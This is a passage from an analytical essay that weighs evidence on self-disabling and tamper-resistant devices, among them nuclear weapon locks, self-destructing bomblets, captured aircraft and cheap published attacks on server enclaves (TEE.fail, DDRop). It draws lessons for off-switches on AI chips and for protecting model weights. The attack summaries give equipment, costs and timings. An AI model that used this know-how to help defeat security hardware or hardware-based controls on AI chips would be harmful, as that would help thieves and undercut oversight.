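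A lock that quietly ruins one part of a weapon is also gentler than the method soldiers already had. Under a 1961 manual, they were to blow up their weapons with explosive charges, without a nuclear explosion, if an enemy was about to overrun the site. Stevens later watched troops rehearse this across Europe. He admired their speed, and only afterwards thought about the damage that destroying the weapons together would do to the surroundings. In 1964 the Army raised concerns about destroying many weapons together, and Sandia offered a system to stagger the explosions, but the Army turned it down. A lock that ruins one part avoids most of this damage, so designers can let it react to weaker evidence of theft. The owner still loses a weapon each time it reacts by mistake.

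### Attacks by the designers' colleagues

There is no public case of a thief, a rebel or a foreign government defeating a PAL, but there is one of an engineer defeating a prototype of the first electromechanical lock. Sandia sent the prototype to the National Security Agency, the government's codebreakers, who spent about two weeks trying to find its code and failed. John Kane, who worked in the same division as the lock's inventor, was not satisfied with that result and, after some experiments, found a way to recover the code, according to Stevens.

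This was a laboratory attack on a prototype, by a man with every advantage, and Stevens does not report what it cost or how long it took. He worked on weapon safety, not on the locks, and drew this part of his history from documents and an earlier paper of his own. Even so, the episode shows that a failed attack can give false assurance. Two weeks of work by one of the most capable organisations in the world had wrongly suggested that the lock was sound. Stevens concludes that close knowledge of small electromechanical switches mattered more than independence from the designer. Anyone evaluating a locked AI chip would therefore want attackers who build chips as well as attackers who break codes.

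Between 1963 and 1965, Sandia paid two outside firms to attack the main designs for a lock that would disable the weapon, and set up its own team to do the same. The engineers had no specification to test against, because nobody had defined who the attackers were or how the weapon should respond to them. The team also attacked only the hardware. It did not test how people stored, sent and changed the codes, even though a traitor or a careless clerk could compromise them at any of those steps.

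Work on these self-disabling locks was finished by about 1965 but then shelved because no branch of the military had asked for it. The later Categories D and F put the idea into service. Peter Stein and Peter Feaver, who published a study of the locks in 1987, reported the belief that even someone with the drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not detonate such a weapon without its code. Agnew disagreed, saying in 2005 that people with real access who "can fool around with them long enough" can bypass any such device, however clever. He had left Los Alamos in 1979 and may not have known the newest designs. The tests that could settle the matter are secret, so readers have only the conflicting opinions of insiders.

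### Strong links and weak links

American nuclear weapons also carry separate devices to prevent accidents, and the public evidence about these is much better. A strong link is a switch that isolates the detonating circuit. One strong link closes only when it receives a distinctive signal indicating human intent, and another closes only when it senses the motion of a real flight to the target. A weak link is a part that fails early under abnormal conditions, for example by melting in a fire, disabling the weapon before heat can damage the strong links.

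In an accident, the chance that the weapon's electrical system sets off a nuclear explosion must be less than one in a million. Analysis and tests gave designers confidence that a single strong link would fail less than once in a thousand such accidents, so they used two that work independently. They publish a good deal about the distinctive signal because it protects against accidents, but a PAL is meant to stop people, so its code has to stay secret. Sandia keeps the two systems apart, with separate hardware and, for many years, separate departments.

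Well-tested safety devices protected only the weapons that had them. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber carrying two bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and the fall set off all but one of the safety mechanisms in one of the bombs, according to published accounts. Stevens writes that a modification kit that would have made the bomb safer in such an accident already existed, but the Air Force had not yet installed it.

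Crews also switched safety devices off. The B61-5 was the first bomb with the improved safety hardware, but the ageing F-4 aircraft that carried it for NATO could not send the required signal in flight. Ground crews could either give the signal themselves or turn a bypass switch that the designers had put on the bomb's case. Stevens argued that crews should give the signal as late as possible, when they entered the PAL code. The Air Force instead chose to bypass the device when it loaded the bomb, which made the day's work easier but left its aircraft on peacetime alert with one of the two safety features out of use.

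### Twelve years late

Kennedy's widest option was due to be completed in August 1964. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Jupiter missiles in Turkey still had no PALs, so protection against unauthorized firing depended on an order. Kennedy had the Joint Chiefs order the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone fire them without the president's permission.

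In 1974 two members of NATO, presumably Greece and Turkey, fought each other. The US Secretary of Defense learned that many American tactical weapons still had no PALs and that some of the two countries' commanders wanted the weapons. The Joint Committee had feared this situation in 1960. Fitting the remaining locks took two more years. In 1981 about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still relied on mechanical combination locks, which Wiesner had proposed for some bombs as an interim measure.

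The obstacles were that old weapons stayed in service, the new locks did not fit them, and the people who had to install the locks had never wanted them. Neither price nor technology was the obstacle, since he had called the price small and the first kits reached Air Force units about seven months after the funding arrived. A law requiring off-switches in AI chips would depend on manufacturers and customers who may not want them either.

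A lock can also be installed but left unlocked. When B-1 bombers stood on alert, crews unlocked the PALs in their bombs before take-off, because the aircraft's designers had left out the equipment to unlock them in flight, apparently to save money. A separate coded control then kept the crew from releasing the bombs without an authorisation message.

### The eight zeros

The best-known failure concerns Minuteman, a long-range missile kept by the Air Force in underground silos in the United States. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who became a critic of nuclear policy, wrote in 2004 that the code to unlock these missiles had been 00000000 until 1977, and that every crew knew it. When Congress asked about this, the Pentagon replied that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable a MM ICBM" (a Minuteman missile), according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code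 Was Never '00000000'*.

Blair (2015) replied with documents. A technical manual in force in June 1973 shows a panel with eight numbered wheels, all at zero, and gives that as their setting "under normal conditions". To unlock the missiles, a crew member turned a switch beside the wheels. According to Blair, the launch checklist had no step for entering a code. The March 1978 manual shows a different panel, and the checklist has a new step for entering an unlock code.

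He also found the reason for the change in the official history of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles. The command wanted to save money by employing fewer crews, who would then have to work more often, so it decided to let one of the two officers on duty sleep. With only one officer awake, it needed to stop the control centre from launching on its own. The history describes this as "removing the launch enable code" from the centre. From 1977 the centre received the code in the message that ordered the launch.

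The parts of the Air Force's reply that journalists have published contain no comparable evidence. According to a summary on the blog Commonplace Facts (2020), the Air Force said that a crew first unlocks the missile, and two separate control centres must then order the launch with codes that neither of them stores. That may be true today, but Blair argues that it was not true before 1977. His documents are hard to reconcile with the denial unless the Air Force means that a setting everybody knows is not a code. If so, the denial is accurate, but the missiles had no working lock against their own crews.

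Kennedy's order covered weapons in NATO commands, which did not include Minuteman, so the popular claim that the Air Force disobeyed it goes further than the evidence. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off any decision on PALs for the missile until a feasibility study was ready. Blair himself accused the Air Force of violating the spirit of the order. The popular claim that a single madman could have started a war also goes further than the evidence. Launching took two officers in each control centre, and if the rule about two centres already applied, four people would have had to agree. But Blair says that crews had been sleeping on duty all along, in breach of the rules, so the presence of other officers gave less protection than it appeared to on paper.

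Defeating a lock this way takes no skill, equipment or money. The lock's operators cared more about launching on time than about preventing a launch, and they chose its setting accordingly. An inspector who checked only that each control centre had a lock would have passed them all.

### Orders instead of locks

The US Navy did not use PALs at sea. It reasoned that thieves could hardly reach a weapon on a submarine, that no foreign troops had custody of it, and that a code might never reach a submerged vessel. A launch instead required several keys and the cooperation of most of the crew. The Navy did activate the PALs on some weapons, such as nuclear depth charges, when they came ashore. In the 1990s it planned to add a coded control to its missile submarines.

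Britain trusted its officers even further. When the government's chief scientific adviser, Solly Zuckerman, proposed PALs in 1966, the Royal Navy objected that it would be offensive to suggest that senior officers might disobey orders. Until 1998 the Royal Air Force armed its own nuclear bombs with a key like that of a bicycle lock, and no code. A British submarine's officers can still launch their missiles without a code from the shore, though no one can do it alone.

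As far as the public knows, neither navy has launched a nuclear weapon without authority. Weapons with PALs have the same record, so the record proves little about the hardware. Procedures work as long as the people around the weapon watch one another and mostly want to obey. Nobody is watching a thief who has stolen a model's weights in this way, so the naval experience is relevant only to the AI developer's own staff. The developer could require several of them to agree before anyone copies a model.

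The United States has also tried to interest other countries in the locks. It approached the Soviet Union as early as 1971, but the Soviets declined. By one account they relied on layers of people watching other people, although a former Soviet general has implied that they had some technical controls. Agnew wanted to help India and Pakistan with the locks because he feared that a sergeant there might have more control over a bomb than the head of government. Linton Brooks, who then ran the US nuclear weapons agency, told him that government lawyers read the Non-Proliferation Treaty as forbidding such help.

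### A clean record with few trials

No PAL has publicly failed against a real attacker, but this is little evidence that PALs are secure, because nobody outside the government knows of a case in which someone stole a weapon with a PAL and tried to defeat the lock. If 100 separate attempts with the same chance of success had all failed, that chance would be below about 3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. After two failed attempts, the upper limit would be 78 per cent, and with no attempts the data would set no upper limit.

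The guards are the main reason for the lack of public cases. A thief would have to get past fences and soldiers to reach the lock, then keep the weapon hidden during one of the largest searches in history. Few people want a stolen bomb, and governments would have good reason to conceal a theft or a near miss. It is therefore impossible to say how much the lock itself contributes to the lack of cases. Model weights would lose all outer protection of this kind as soon as they were stolen.

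Ukraine came closer to testing these locks than any thief has. When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, about 1,900 strategic warheads were on Ukrainian territory, and Ukrainian forces came to guard many of them. Moscow kept the launch codes. Ukraine had unusual technical expertise, because a factory in Dnipropetrovsk had built many of the missiles and a firm in Kharkiv had designed guidance systems for them. Analysts disagreed about whether Ukraine would need months or years to gain full control of the weapons.

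Ukraine gave up the warheads in return for compensation and the security assurances of the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, and the last of them left for Russia in June 1996. Lacking the codes probably weakened Ukraine's case for keeping them, since weapons a country cannot fire are a poor deterrent in the short run. Keeping them would also have isolated Ukraine and required expensive maintenance. There is no public evidence that Ukraine tried to bypass the controls, so the four and a half years it held the warheads do not measure how long the controls would have withstood an attempt.

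## Field data from other weapons: self-destructing munitions and captured equipment

No thief is publicly known to have tried to defeat a coded lock on a nuclear weapon, but armies have used other self-disabling devices in large numbers, and people have counted the failures afterwards. The best counts are for cluster munitions, shells or bombs that open in the air and scatter dozens or hundreds of bomblets. Some bomblets don't explode when they land and can kill a farmer or a child years later, so manufacturers began to add a self-destruct device that blows up the bomblet if its main fuze fails. Nobody tries to defeat these devices, so their record shows how often a self-disabling mechanism fails through ordinary faults alone.

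### The M85 in Lebanon

The Israeli M85 had the best reputation of the self-destructing bomblets. Its makers and several governments said that fewer than 1 per cent became duds. According to Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian organisation that clears mines, Norway and many other countries bought such weapons because of test results like these.

British commanders fired 102,802 M85 bomblets in southern Iraq in 2003, assuming that 0.74 per cent, or about 760, would fail to explode. A Norwegian bomb-disposal expert who worked there remembered finding two to four duds for every shell of 49 bomblets, or 4 to 8 per cent, though nobody had kept systematic records.

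*M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) reports better data from southern Lebanon, where Israel used the bomblet in 2006. King was a former British Army bomb-disposal officer, Dullum worked for Norway's defence research establishment and Østern for Norwegian People's Aid. Israel had not released its firing records, so they worked out how many bomblets had fallen from what the shells left on the ground. Each shell carried 49 bomblets and left an empty casing and part of its base. They confirmed 19 M85 sites and studied six in detail. A trained team searched four of those six above and below ground, and three sites gave firm figures.

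| Site | Shells that opened normally | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBU 804 | At most 4 | 196 | At least 19 | At least 9.6% |
| CBU 805 | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| CBU 601 Alpha | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

They counted cautiously. At the third site they left out three more shells, which had hit the ground unopened or opened too low, along with the 43 duds from them. Including these would have raised the site's failure rate to 25 per cent. Conditions also favoured the bomblets, since the ground was mostly hard, the weather was good and the gun crews were not under fire.

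Clearance workers reported a site only if it had duds, so the sample was not random and might exclude shells that worked perfectly. But this bias cannot explain why the eight shells in the table left more than five duds each. If each bomblet had an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, about 61 per cent of shells would leave no duds, and the others would leave 1.3 on average.

A more serious limit is the sample of only eight shells, all fired by one army. The M85s found in Lebanon all dated from 1990, so a bad batch could have raised the failure rate. At another site, a clearance organisation estimated a rate of only 1.5 to 3 per cent, but its search was brief and it wanted a full team to repeat it. Switzerland and some other owners argued that they had improved their versions. King and colleagues replied that such small changes would not affect most causes of failure. Their figures are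 strong evidence that the failure rate in combat can be ten times the advertised one, but weaker evidence about the average across all armies' M85s.

The M85 still failed less often than other submunitions. Human Rights Watch's *Flooding South Lebanon* reports that clearance experts put the failure rate of many of Israel's submunitions in Lebanon at about 25 per cent. Norwegian People's Aid's *NPA's reactions to the US transfer of cluster munitions to Ukraine* estimates a rate of at least 20 per cent for two older American types without a self-destruct device. King and colleagues could not tell how much of the M85's advantage came from the self-destruct device and how much from newer stock and better manufacturing.

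### How 9,408 firings tested a device 35 times

In 2006 Norway fired 9,408 M85 bomblets at a flat range covered in hard gravel, and 104 of them, or 1.11 per cent, were duds. This was a limited test of the self-destruct device, because the main fuze nearly always worked on hard gravel and the device had a chance to act only 35 times. It worked 26 times, a success rate of 74 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 58 to 86 per cent. Without the device, the dud rate would have been 1.38 per cent, only slightly higher than the 1.11 per cent Norway announced.

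The other 95 duds had never armed. In the M85, the self-destruct device works only after the bomblet has armed, and it uses the same detonator as the main fuze. A failure to arm or a faulty detonator therefore disables both the main fuze and the self-destruct device. The backup would have mattered much more on soft ground, where the main fuze fails more often.

Tests of an off-switch for AI chips could mislead in the same way. Suppose a manufacturer runs 10,000 chips for a year and reports that 99.9 per cent behaved as intended. If permits lapsed on only 35 of them, the figure would mostly reflect how chips with valid permits behaved, and would be very little evidence of whether the lock works.

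The published averages also masked higher failure rates in bad conditions. When the Norwegians fired with their strongest propellant charge, which makes the shell spin faster, the failure rate rose to 1.47 per cent. Some other armies have guns that can fire with even more force. Britain's defence ministry combined a 2.3 per cent result from a 2005 trial with the 0.74 per cent from its acceptance tests, and announced 1.9 per cent. No trial reproduced the effects of tired soldiers, years of poor storage or dense vegetation.

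The manufacturer also quoted a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06 per cent, which included only duds that had fully armed. In Lebanon about half of the duds were armed, so the comparable rate was around 5 per cent, about 80 times higher. The unarmed duds excluded from this rate can also explode. Norwegian researchers expected them to survive rough handling, but when they tumbled 133 in cement mixers, 32 exploded.

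The low official figure may itself have caused harm. Human Rights Watch, which King and colleagues cite, argued that it led British forces in Iraq to take less care over where they fired. Similarly, trust in coded locks made American officials in the 1960s more willing to place nuclear weapons with allies.

The study informed the negotiations for the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans bomblets like the M85 despite their self-destruct devices. Norwegian People's Aid reissued the study unchanged in September 2025, after Lithuania left the treaty.

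### Mines that run out of battery

American self-destructing landmines have a battery-powered timer that blows up the mine after a set period, between four hours and 15 days. If the timer fails, the battery still runs down within a few months, and the mine cannot fire without it. When the Pentagon announced a new landmine policy in January 2020, it put the chance that a mine would still be live after its set period at six in a million.

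An earlier official estimate was far below the number of failures reported in the field. In 2002 Congress's auditor, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reviewed the Gulf War of 1991, in which US forces had used about 118,000 of these mines. The Pentagon expected one in 10,000, or about 12 in all, to fail to destroy itself. A contractor who cleared one sector of Kuwait reported nearly 2,000 that had failed to do so, about 1.7 per cent of all of these mines used in the war.

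The contractor's count is consistent with the claim that almost no mines stay live, because a mine that failed to explode could still have gone dead when its battery ran down. The battery is also a more dependable backup than the M85's self-destruct device, because it runs down on its own, while the M85's device has to burn a fuse and fire a detonator. An AI chip whose permit expires has the same advantage over one that needs a shutdown command, provided that it has a reliable clock.

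### The EP-3 on Hainan

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided over the South China Sea with a US Navy EP-3, an aircraft that intercepts radio and radar signals. The fighter crashed and its pilot died. The damaged EP-3 landed at a Chinese airfield on Hainan Island, and China held the 24 crew members for 11 days (Congressional Research Service, *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001*, 2001).

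The EP-3's crew began destroying classified material as soon as the pilot decided to land on Hainan, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *EP-3 Collision, Crew Detainment, Release, and Homecoming*. They had to do it by hand, and by published accounts they used an axe and poured coffee into the electronics.

The Navy and the National Security Agency finished a damage assessment three months later. It stayed secret until The Intercept's *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017) described a copy leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor. The crew had thrown most of the keys for secure communications out of the aircraft, along with data on radars, according to the published text, The Intercept's *EP-3 Damage Assessment*. China still got sensitive interception equipment, large volumes of technical data and policy directives. The Intercept called the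 exposure of secrets substantial but not catastrophic.

A separate Navy report, which journalists obtained in censored form, found no fault with the crew. But it recommended that crews practise emergency destruction in regular training, CBS News reported. The airmen had apparently not rehearsed this demanding procedure enough before they had to carry it out in a crippled aircraft.

The crew got rid of light, loose items but could do much less about equipment built into the aircraft. Designers can reduce this problem by encrypting all the sensitive data on a machine. Erasing one short key then makes all the data unreadable, and a circuit can do that much faster than a person can destroy equipment with an axe. An AI developer could protect a terabyte of stored weights this way, but erasing the key would not disable a copy that thieves had already decrypted or had taken along with the key.

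Automatic destruction would have been difficult on the EP-3, because the mechanism would have had to distinguish an emergency landing in China from one in Japan, in an aircraft with damaged instruments and 24 people on board. The pilot knew which country he was landing in and gave the order to destroy the equipment, but the crew lacked a fast way to carry it out.

### The RQ-170 in Iran

In December 2011 Iran announced that it had brought down an American RQ-170 stealth surveillance drone, and state television showed one that looked nearly intact. President Obama said the United States had asked for it back, which confirmed that the drone was American. The United States has not said whether it carried any self-disabling devices, but if it did, they did not destroy the airframe.

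Iran's account of the capture is much more doubtful. Its officials said electronic-warfare specialists had taken control of the drone and landed it, and an Iranian engineer told the *Christian Science Monitor* the specialists had fed it false navigation signals. American officials blamed a malfunction. Both governments had reasons to prefer their own version, and neither has published conclusive evidence.

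Iran also said it had decoded the drone's memory, and in 2013 it broadcast aerial footage that it said came from the aircraft. Even if genuine, the footage doesn't show that Iran broke any encryption, because the drone may have stored the video unencrypted.

There is better evidence that Iran copied the design. It displayed a copy in 2014 and later that year said one had flown. In February 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone and said Iran had modelled it on the RQ-170. So Iran probably had a flying copy of the shape within about six years of capturing the original, and perhaps within three. There is no public proof that it reproduced the sensors or the stealth materials.

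Iran had to understand the aircraft and build a factory before it could make more. Someone who steals an AI model can skip both steps, because a copy of the weights works as well as the original. So the years Iran needed are a poor guide to how long a stolen model would stay out of use.

### What the auditors found

In 1999, before it lost either aircraft, the Pentagon told the armed services to build "anti-tamper" protection into weapons, such as encrypted software and opaque coatings that make a chip hard to take apart without ruining it. In *The Role and Nature of Anti-Tamper Techniques in U.S. Defense Acquisition*, Huber and Scott described the technology as relatively new and gave three reasons for it: foreign sales, accidental loss and capture in war. The aim was to delay people who take captured equipment apart to learn how it works, since nobody expected to stop them permanently.

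Five years later, GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2004) found problems with the policy. GAO interviewed officials from 17 weapons programmes and examined six in depth. Two of the six expected protection to add about 10 per cent to costs, which meant $31 million for a receiver in one programme and $56 million on the other's budget. A third signed a $12.5 million contract after rejecting some of the techniques in its contractor's $35 million proposal, and officials there said the work contributed to a six-month delay. A fourth estimated that protecting two technologies would cost $87 million, half of it for testing, and might take five years.

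Some protection damaged the equipment it was meant to protect. One programme applied a general-purpose coating, which made the system malfunction. It asked a national laboratory for help, but the laboratory's solution melted key components. The contractor finally developed a coating that worked. Another programme needed a technique whose due date had slipped from 2002 to 2006. In the meantime, it relied on American personnel to keep the equipment in a locked room abroad.

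Officials also disagreed about what to protect. The policy covered "critical" technologies, but each programme manager largely decided what that meant. One manager listed 400 critical technologies in a single system, which intelligence analysts cut to about 50. In another case, two services used the same technology, but at first only one protected it. An enemy could have learned its secrets from the other service's equipment, a class break that better protection of the first service's version could not have prevented.

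GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2008) found that the Army and the Navy still defined the key terms differently. Intelligence agencies had given some programmes contradictory assessments of what foreign countries could take apart and copy. Four of five programmes that had reached the stage of choosing a protection had trouble working out how much was enough. GAO wanted binding instructions for the whole Defense Department, but the department disagreed, saying that a directive it was already updating would deal with the problem.

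The Department of Defense later improved its training and guidance, and replaced the original memos with a formal directive, *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015). The directive requires evaluators from outside a programme to check its anti-tamper protection. But the department never set up the continuing review of effectiveness that GAO had asked for in 2004. It paid for a single study, which GAO called "a one time snapshot". GAO's *Critical Technologies* (2015) reported that designers had begun to add protection earlier in development, but neither GAO nor the department had evaluated the effect. A GAO summary archived in December 2020, *Ensuring the Effective Protection of Technologies Critical to U.S. National Security Interests*, still called for measures of how well anti-tamper protection worked.

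Outsiders could check the M85's failure rate by examining the ground where it had been used. Nobody has published a comparable figure for anti-tamper protection, such as how many months it delays a skilled laboratory. The Pentagon may have secret figures from its evaluators, but those would also come from tests. The M85 failed about ten times as often in Lebanon as in its tests, even though the ground there was mostly hard and the crews were not under fire. A failed test attack can also give false assurance, as happened with the early nuclear lock whose code the National Security Agency could not find. A foreign laboratory might have several years to work on a captured chip.

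Programme managers had good reasons to leave protection until late. It was an extra requirement that usually came without extra money, and their superiors judged them on cost and schedule. Skipping it saved money immediately, while any harm would come years later, after an export or capture that might never happen. Some programmes planned to add protection only if the government approved the weapon for export. Waiting avoided a possibly unnecessary expense, but adding protection after the design was fixed was harder and more expensive.

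Makers of AI chips would face the same incentives. If an off-switch added 10 per cent to the price of a $30,000 chip, the buyer would pay $3,000 for a feature that mainly benefits other people. The increase might be much lower, because a chip maker could spread the design costs over far more units than a weapons programme can, but a competing chip without the switch would still be cheaper.

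## Laboratory attacks on tamper-resistant hardware

Academics have attacked commercial hardware that works on similar principles to the Pentagon's anti-tamper protection, and have reported what the attacks cost. Their targets include pay-television cards, payment terminals in shops, the devices that protect banks' cryptographic keys, and the server chips that cloud companies rent out.

### How a device notices that someone has opened it

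A tamper-responding device keeps its secret keys in a small memory, surrounds it with a sensor, and erases the keys when the sensor detects a breach. The sensor is usually a mesh of fine wires. A monitor inside continuously measures the mesh's electrical resistance, which changes if someone cuts a wire or connects two of them. The device encrypts everything else of value with the keys, so it only needs to erase the keys.

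*Tamper Resistance* (Anderson and Kuhn, 1996) describes an IBM design from the 1980s that had four layers of wire, about as thick as a human hair, set in hard, opaque resin. Banks also used a simpler design to check customers' PINs, a safe with lid switches that cut the power to the memory when it was opened. A service engineer could have defeated it over two visits. Banks accepted this risk because they kept the safe in a supervised computer room.

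Cutting the power does not always erase a key immediately, because some memory chips hold their contents for seconds afterwards. The devices that hold nuclear unlock codes on US airborne command posts destroy themselves with an explosive charge, but the US military found in tests that chip fragments a millimetre across survived. Programmers then split each key into two parts and stored them more than a millimetre apart.

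The monitor also needs power at all times, even in storage and transit. A small lithium battery can sustain a low-power memory for about ten years, but when it runs out the device loses its keys, just as it would if someone had broken in. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) describes a newer design that needs no battery while it is switched off. The device calculates its key from tiny manufacturing differences in the mesh. Drilling through the mesh changes the measurements, so the device can no longer work out the key. Heat and age change them too, so designers have to allow for some drift while still detecting a careful intruder.

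False alarms have led people to switch sensors off. One family of smartcard chips could detect an abnormally slow clock, which is a sign of certain attacks. But clocks also fluctuate when a card powers up, which caused so many false alarms that the card's operating system stopped using the detector. Anderson and Kuhn add that larger enclosures have more false alarms and that sealed ones trap heat. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers such enclosures for AI chips. Both problems matter for proposals like this, and AI chips run very hot.

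### What a certificate covers

FIPS 140, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the main US standard for devices that hold cryptographic keys. It has four levels, each with stricter physical requirements than the last.

| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts |
| 2 | Seals, coatings or locks that show signs of tampering |
| 3 | A strong enclosure, and erasure of the keys when someone opens a cover or door |
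| 4 | A complete envelope that detects entry from any direction and erases the keys, plus protection against abnormal voltage and temperature |

Two devices certified at the same level for physical security can have quite different protections. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) cites a level 3 device from Amazon's cloud business that has a hard metal case, a removable cover and a switch that erases the keys. It also describes a product with a mesh and voltage and temperature sensors. It concludes that simple switches are weak against sophisticated attackers, while the better products are expensive and inflexible.

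An accredited laboratory checks the device against a list of requirements, within a boundary that the manufacturer has defined. A pass means that the device met those requirements. The check does not measure how much time or money a determined attacker would need to defeat the device, and it does not cover software outside the boundary.

### Cheap defeats of respected devices

IBM engineers sorted attackers into three classes. Clever outsiders have modest equipment and little inside knowledge, knowledgeable insiders have specialist training and good tools, and funded organisations can assemble teams of specialists. Anderson and Kuhn used these classes to judge commercial products and found that outsiders got further in attacking them than the makers' claims suggested.

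The DS5002FP was a security chip that Dallas Semiconductor made for payment terminals and pay-television systems. A European signals intelligence agency had called this series the most secure processors on general sale. The chip encrypted everything it stored in outside memory, used a different key in each unit, and had a connection that let an external alarm erase the key. One version had a protective metal layer over the chip.

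Kuhn defeated the chip's protection in a student laboratory with an ordinary computer and about $300 of other equipment. He had the chip itself and needed less than three months, including the time to design the attack. He recovered all the secrets of some pay-television systems and broke a code lock that Germany's information security agency had set as a challenge. The attack never touched the protective layer or set off the alarm, because it exploited how the chip exchanged data with its memory. Giving each chip a separate key helped little, since the same method worked on every chip.

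The IBM 4758, a module that banks used to protect their keys, had a much better enclosure. It was the first device to earn a certificate at level 4, and no published attack has extracted keys by breaking through the enclosure. In 2001 Mike Bond and Richard Clayton, also at Cambridge, extracted keys through the software that banks used to send it commands. They needed a bank insider's permissions, about 20 minutes with the device, a $995 circuit board and about two days of calculation. The extracted keys could include those that protected customers' PINs. The certificate covered the hardware and its basic built-in software, but not the banking software, which IBM corrected early the next year.

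In 2008 Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson examined two certified payment terminals that were common in British shops. The tamper sensors mostly worked as intended, but a connection that carried customers' card data ran outside the area they protected. Someone with basic technical skills, cheap parts and a short time alone with a terminal could have collected the card details and PINs of customers who used it afterwards. The researchers partly blamed incentives, because manufacturers choose and pay the laboratories that evaluate their products.

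In all three cases, the attackers bypassed the physical protection. An off-switch in an AI chip could fail the same way if its permit check were badly written, even if the enclosure stayed intact.

Attackers who do want to break through the protection often don't need to own the equipment, so its price is a poor guide to what an attack costs. In the 1990s, a machine that cuts and rewires the tracks on a chip cost several million dollars, but pirates could rent time on one. A Cambridge team worked out the layout of Intel's 80386 processor in two weeks, and such a job usually used up about six chips.

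Little is public about attacks by funded organisations. A senior official at a government agency, who read a draft of Anderson and Kuhn's paper, confirmed that nobody can keep a chip's contents from a capable and motivated opponent, and that designers can at most make the attack slower and more expensive. The only packages Anderson and Kuhn knew of that were meant to withstand such an opponent with unsupervised access were sensors for checking compliance with arms-control treaties. One type measured underground nuclear tests. Engineers put it in a steel tube, lowered it into a drill hole and filled the hole with concrete, and inspectors made surprise visits. A data centre could be inspected without warning more easily than it could be encased in concrete.

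### How a server proves what it is running

Cloud customers have a milder version of the same problem, because their data is on machines someone else owns. Intel and AMD sell server processors with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part meant to keep code and data secret even from the machine's owner. The processor encrypts whatever it writes to the server's memory and keeps the key inside the chip, so an operator who reads the memory sees only scrambled data.

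Intel's older trusted execution environment (TEE), SGX, protects a single program or part of one. Its newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a virtual machine, a complete simulated computer that shares a server with others. Nvidia offers similar protection for the processors that run AI models. Researchers have proposed using TEEs to hide model weights from the people who host them.

A customer also needs to know that the machine at the other end is a real TEE. The hardware proves this through attestation, a signed statement of what it is and what software it runs. When the protected software starts, the chip computes a short fingerprint of it, called a measurement. The chip signs the measurement with a private key that the manufacturer has certified. The customer checks the signature and the measurement before sending any secrets, such as the key that decrypts a file of weights.

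*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's system, points out that the measurement identifies the software but does not show that the software is free of faults. According to the primer, a customer still has to trust AMD's manufacturing, its handling of the root keys, and the restraint of whoever physically hosts the machine.

### Attacks for the price of a second-hand laptop

Since September 2025, researchers have disclosed four physical attacks on these server chips. All four use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module. The attacker also controls the server's ordinary software, as the machine's owner would.

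| Attack | Disclosed | Equipment | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Under €50 | Protected data on Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | October 2025 | About $1,000 | The key that signs Intel SGX attestations |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys for Intel SGX and TDX; data on AMD SEV-SNP; trust in Nvidia's attestation |
| DDRop | September 2026 | $159 in parts | Protected memory and honest attestation on Intel TDX; memory integrity on Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP |

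Battering RAM and WireTap worked only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. Researchers at KU Leuven built Battering RAM with colleagues in Birmingham, and KU Leuven warned that maintenance staff with limited access to a server could use it without leaving a trace. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University built WireTap and extracted the attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. The Hacker News (2025) quotes them as saying that the key would let any hacker "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware".

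The same group then moved to DDR5, the memory in current servers. An earlier academic estimate was that such a setup would cost around $170,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built one for under $1,000 with second-hand instruments, tweezers and a soldering iron. They took an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine. A night-shift technician would have time for the attack, which takes three minutes according to Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, or about 15 according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum.

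These attacks work because of a compromise in the chips' design. The older SGX, for personal computers, encrypted the same data differently each time it wrote it. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), this made it resistant to this kind of attack. Intel gave up that feature to extend protection from 512 megabytes of memory to a terabyte. The same data at the same address now always produces the same encrypted text, so an eavesdropper can recognise repeated values. The one-terabyte model in earlier examples would fit in the larger protected memory, but with this weaker encryption.

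DDRop exploits another omission. The processor can detect that a piece of memory is encrypted, but not whether it is the latest version. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, made a server discard memory updates and keep using the old data. On Intel TDX, they could read another customer's protected memory and give a rogue virtual machine the measurement of a trusted one. Intel's optional, stronger mode would prevent the memory reads but not the false measurement. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that, according to the team, no earlier attack had broken the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

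The $159 excludes assembly and research. Nine specialists at four institutions did the research, but they have published the designs and code, so finding the attack will cost the next attacker almost nothing. In the earlier illustration of a chip lock, finding the attack cost $50 million and applying it cost $5,000 per chip. Here, the parts for each server cost about a thirtieth of that $5,000.

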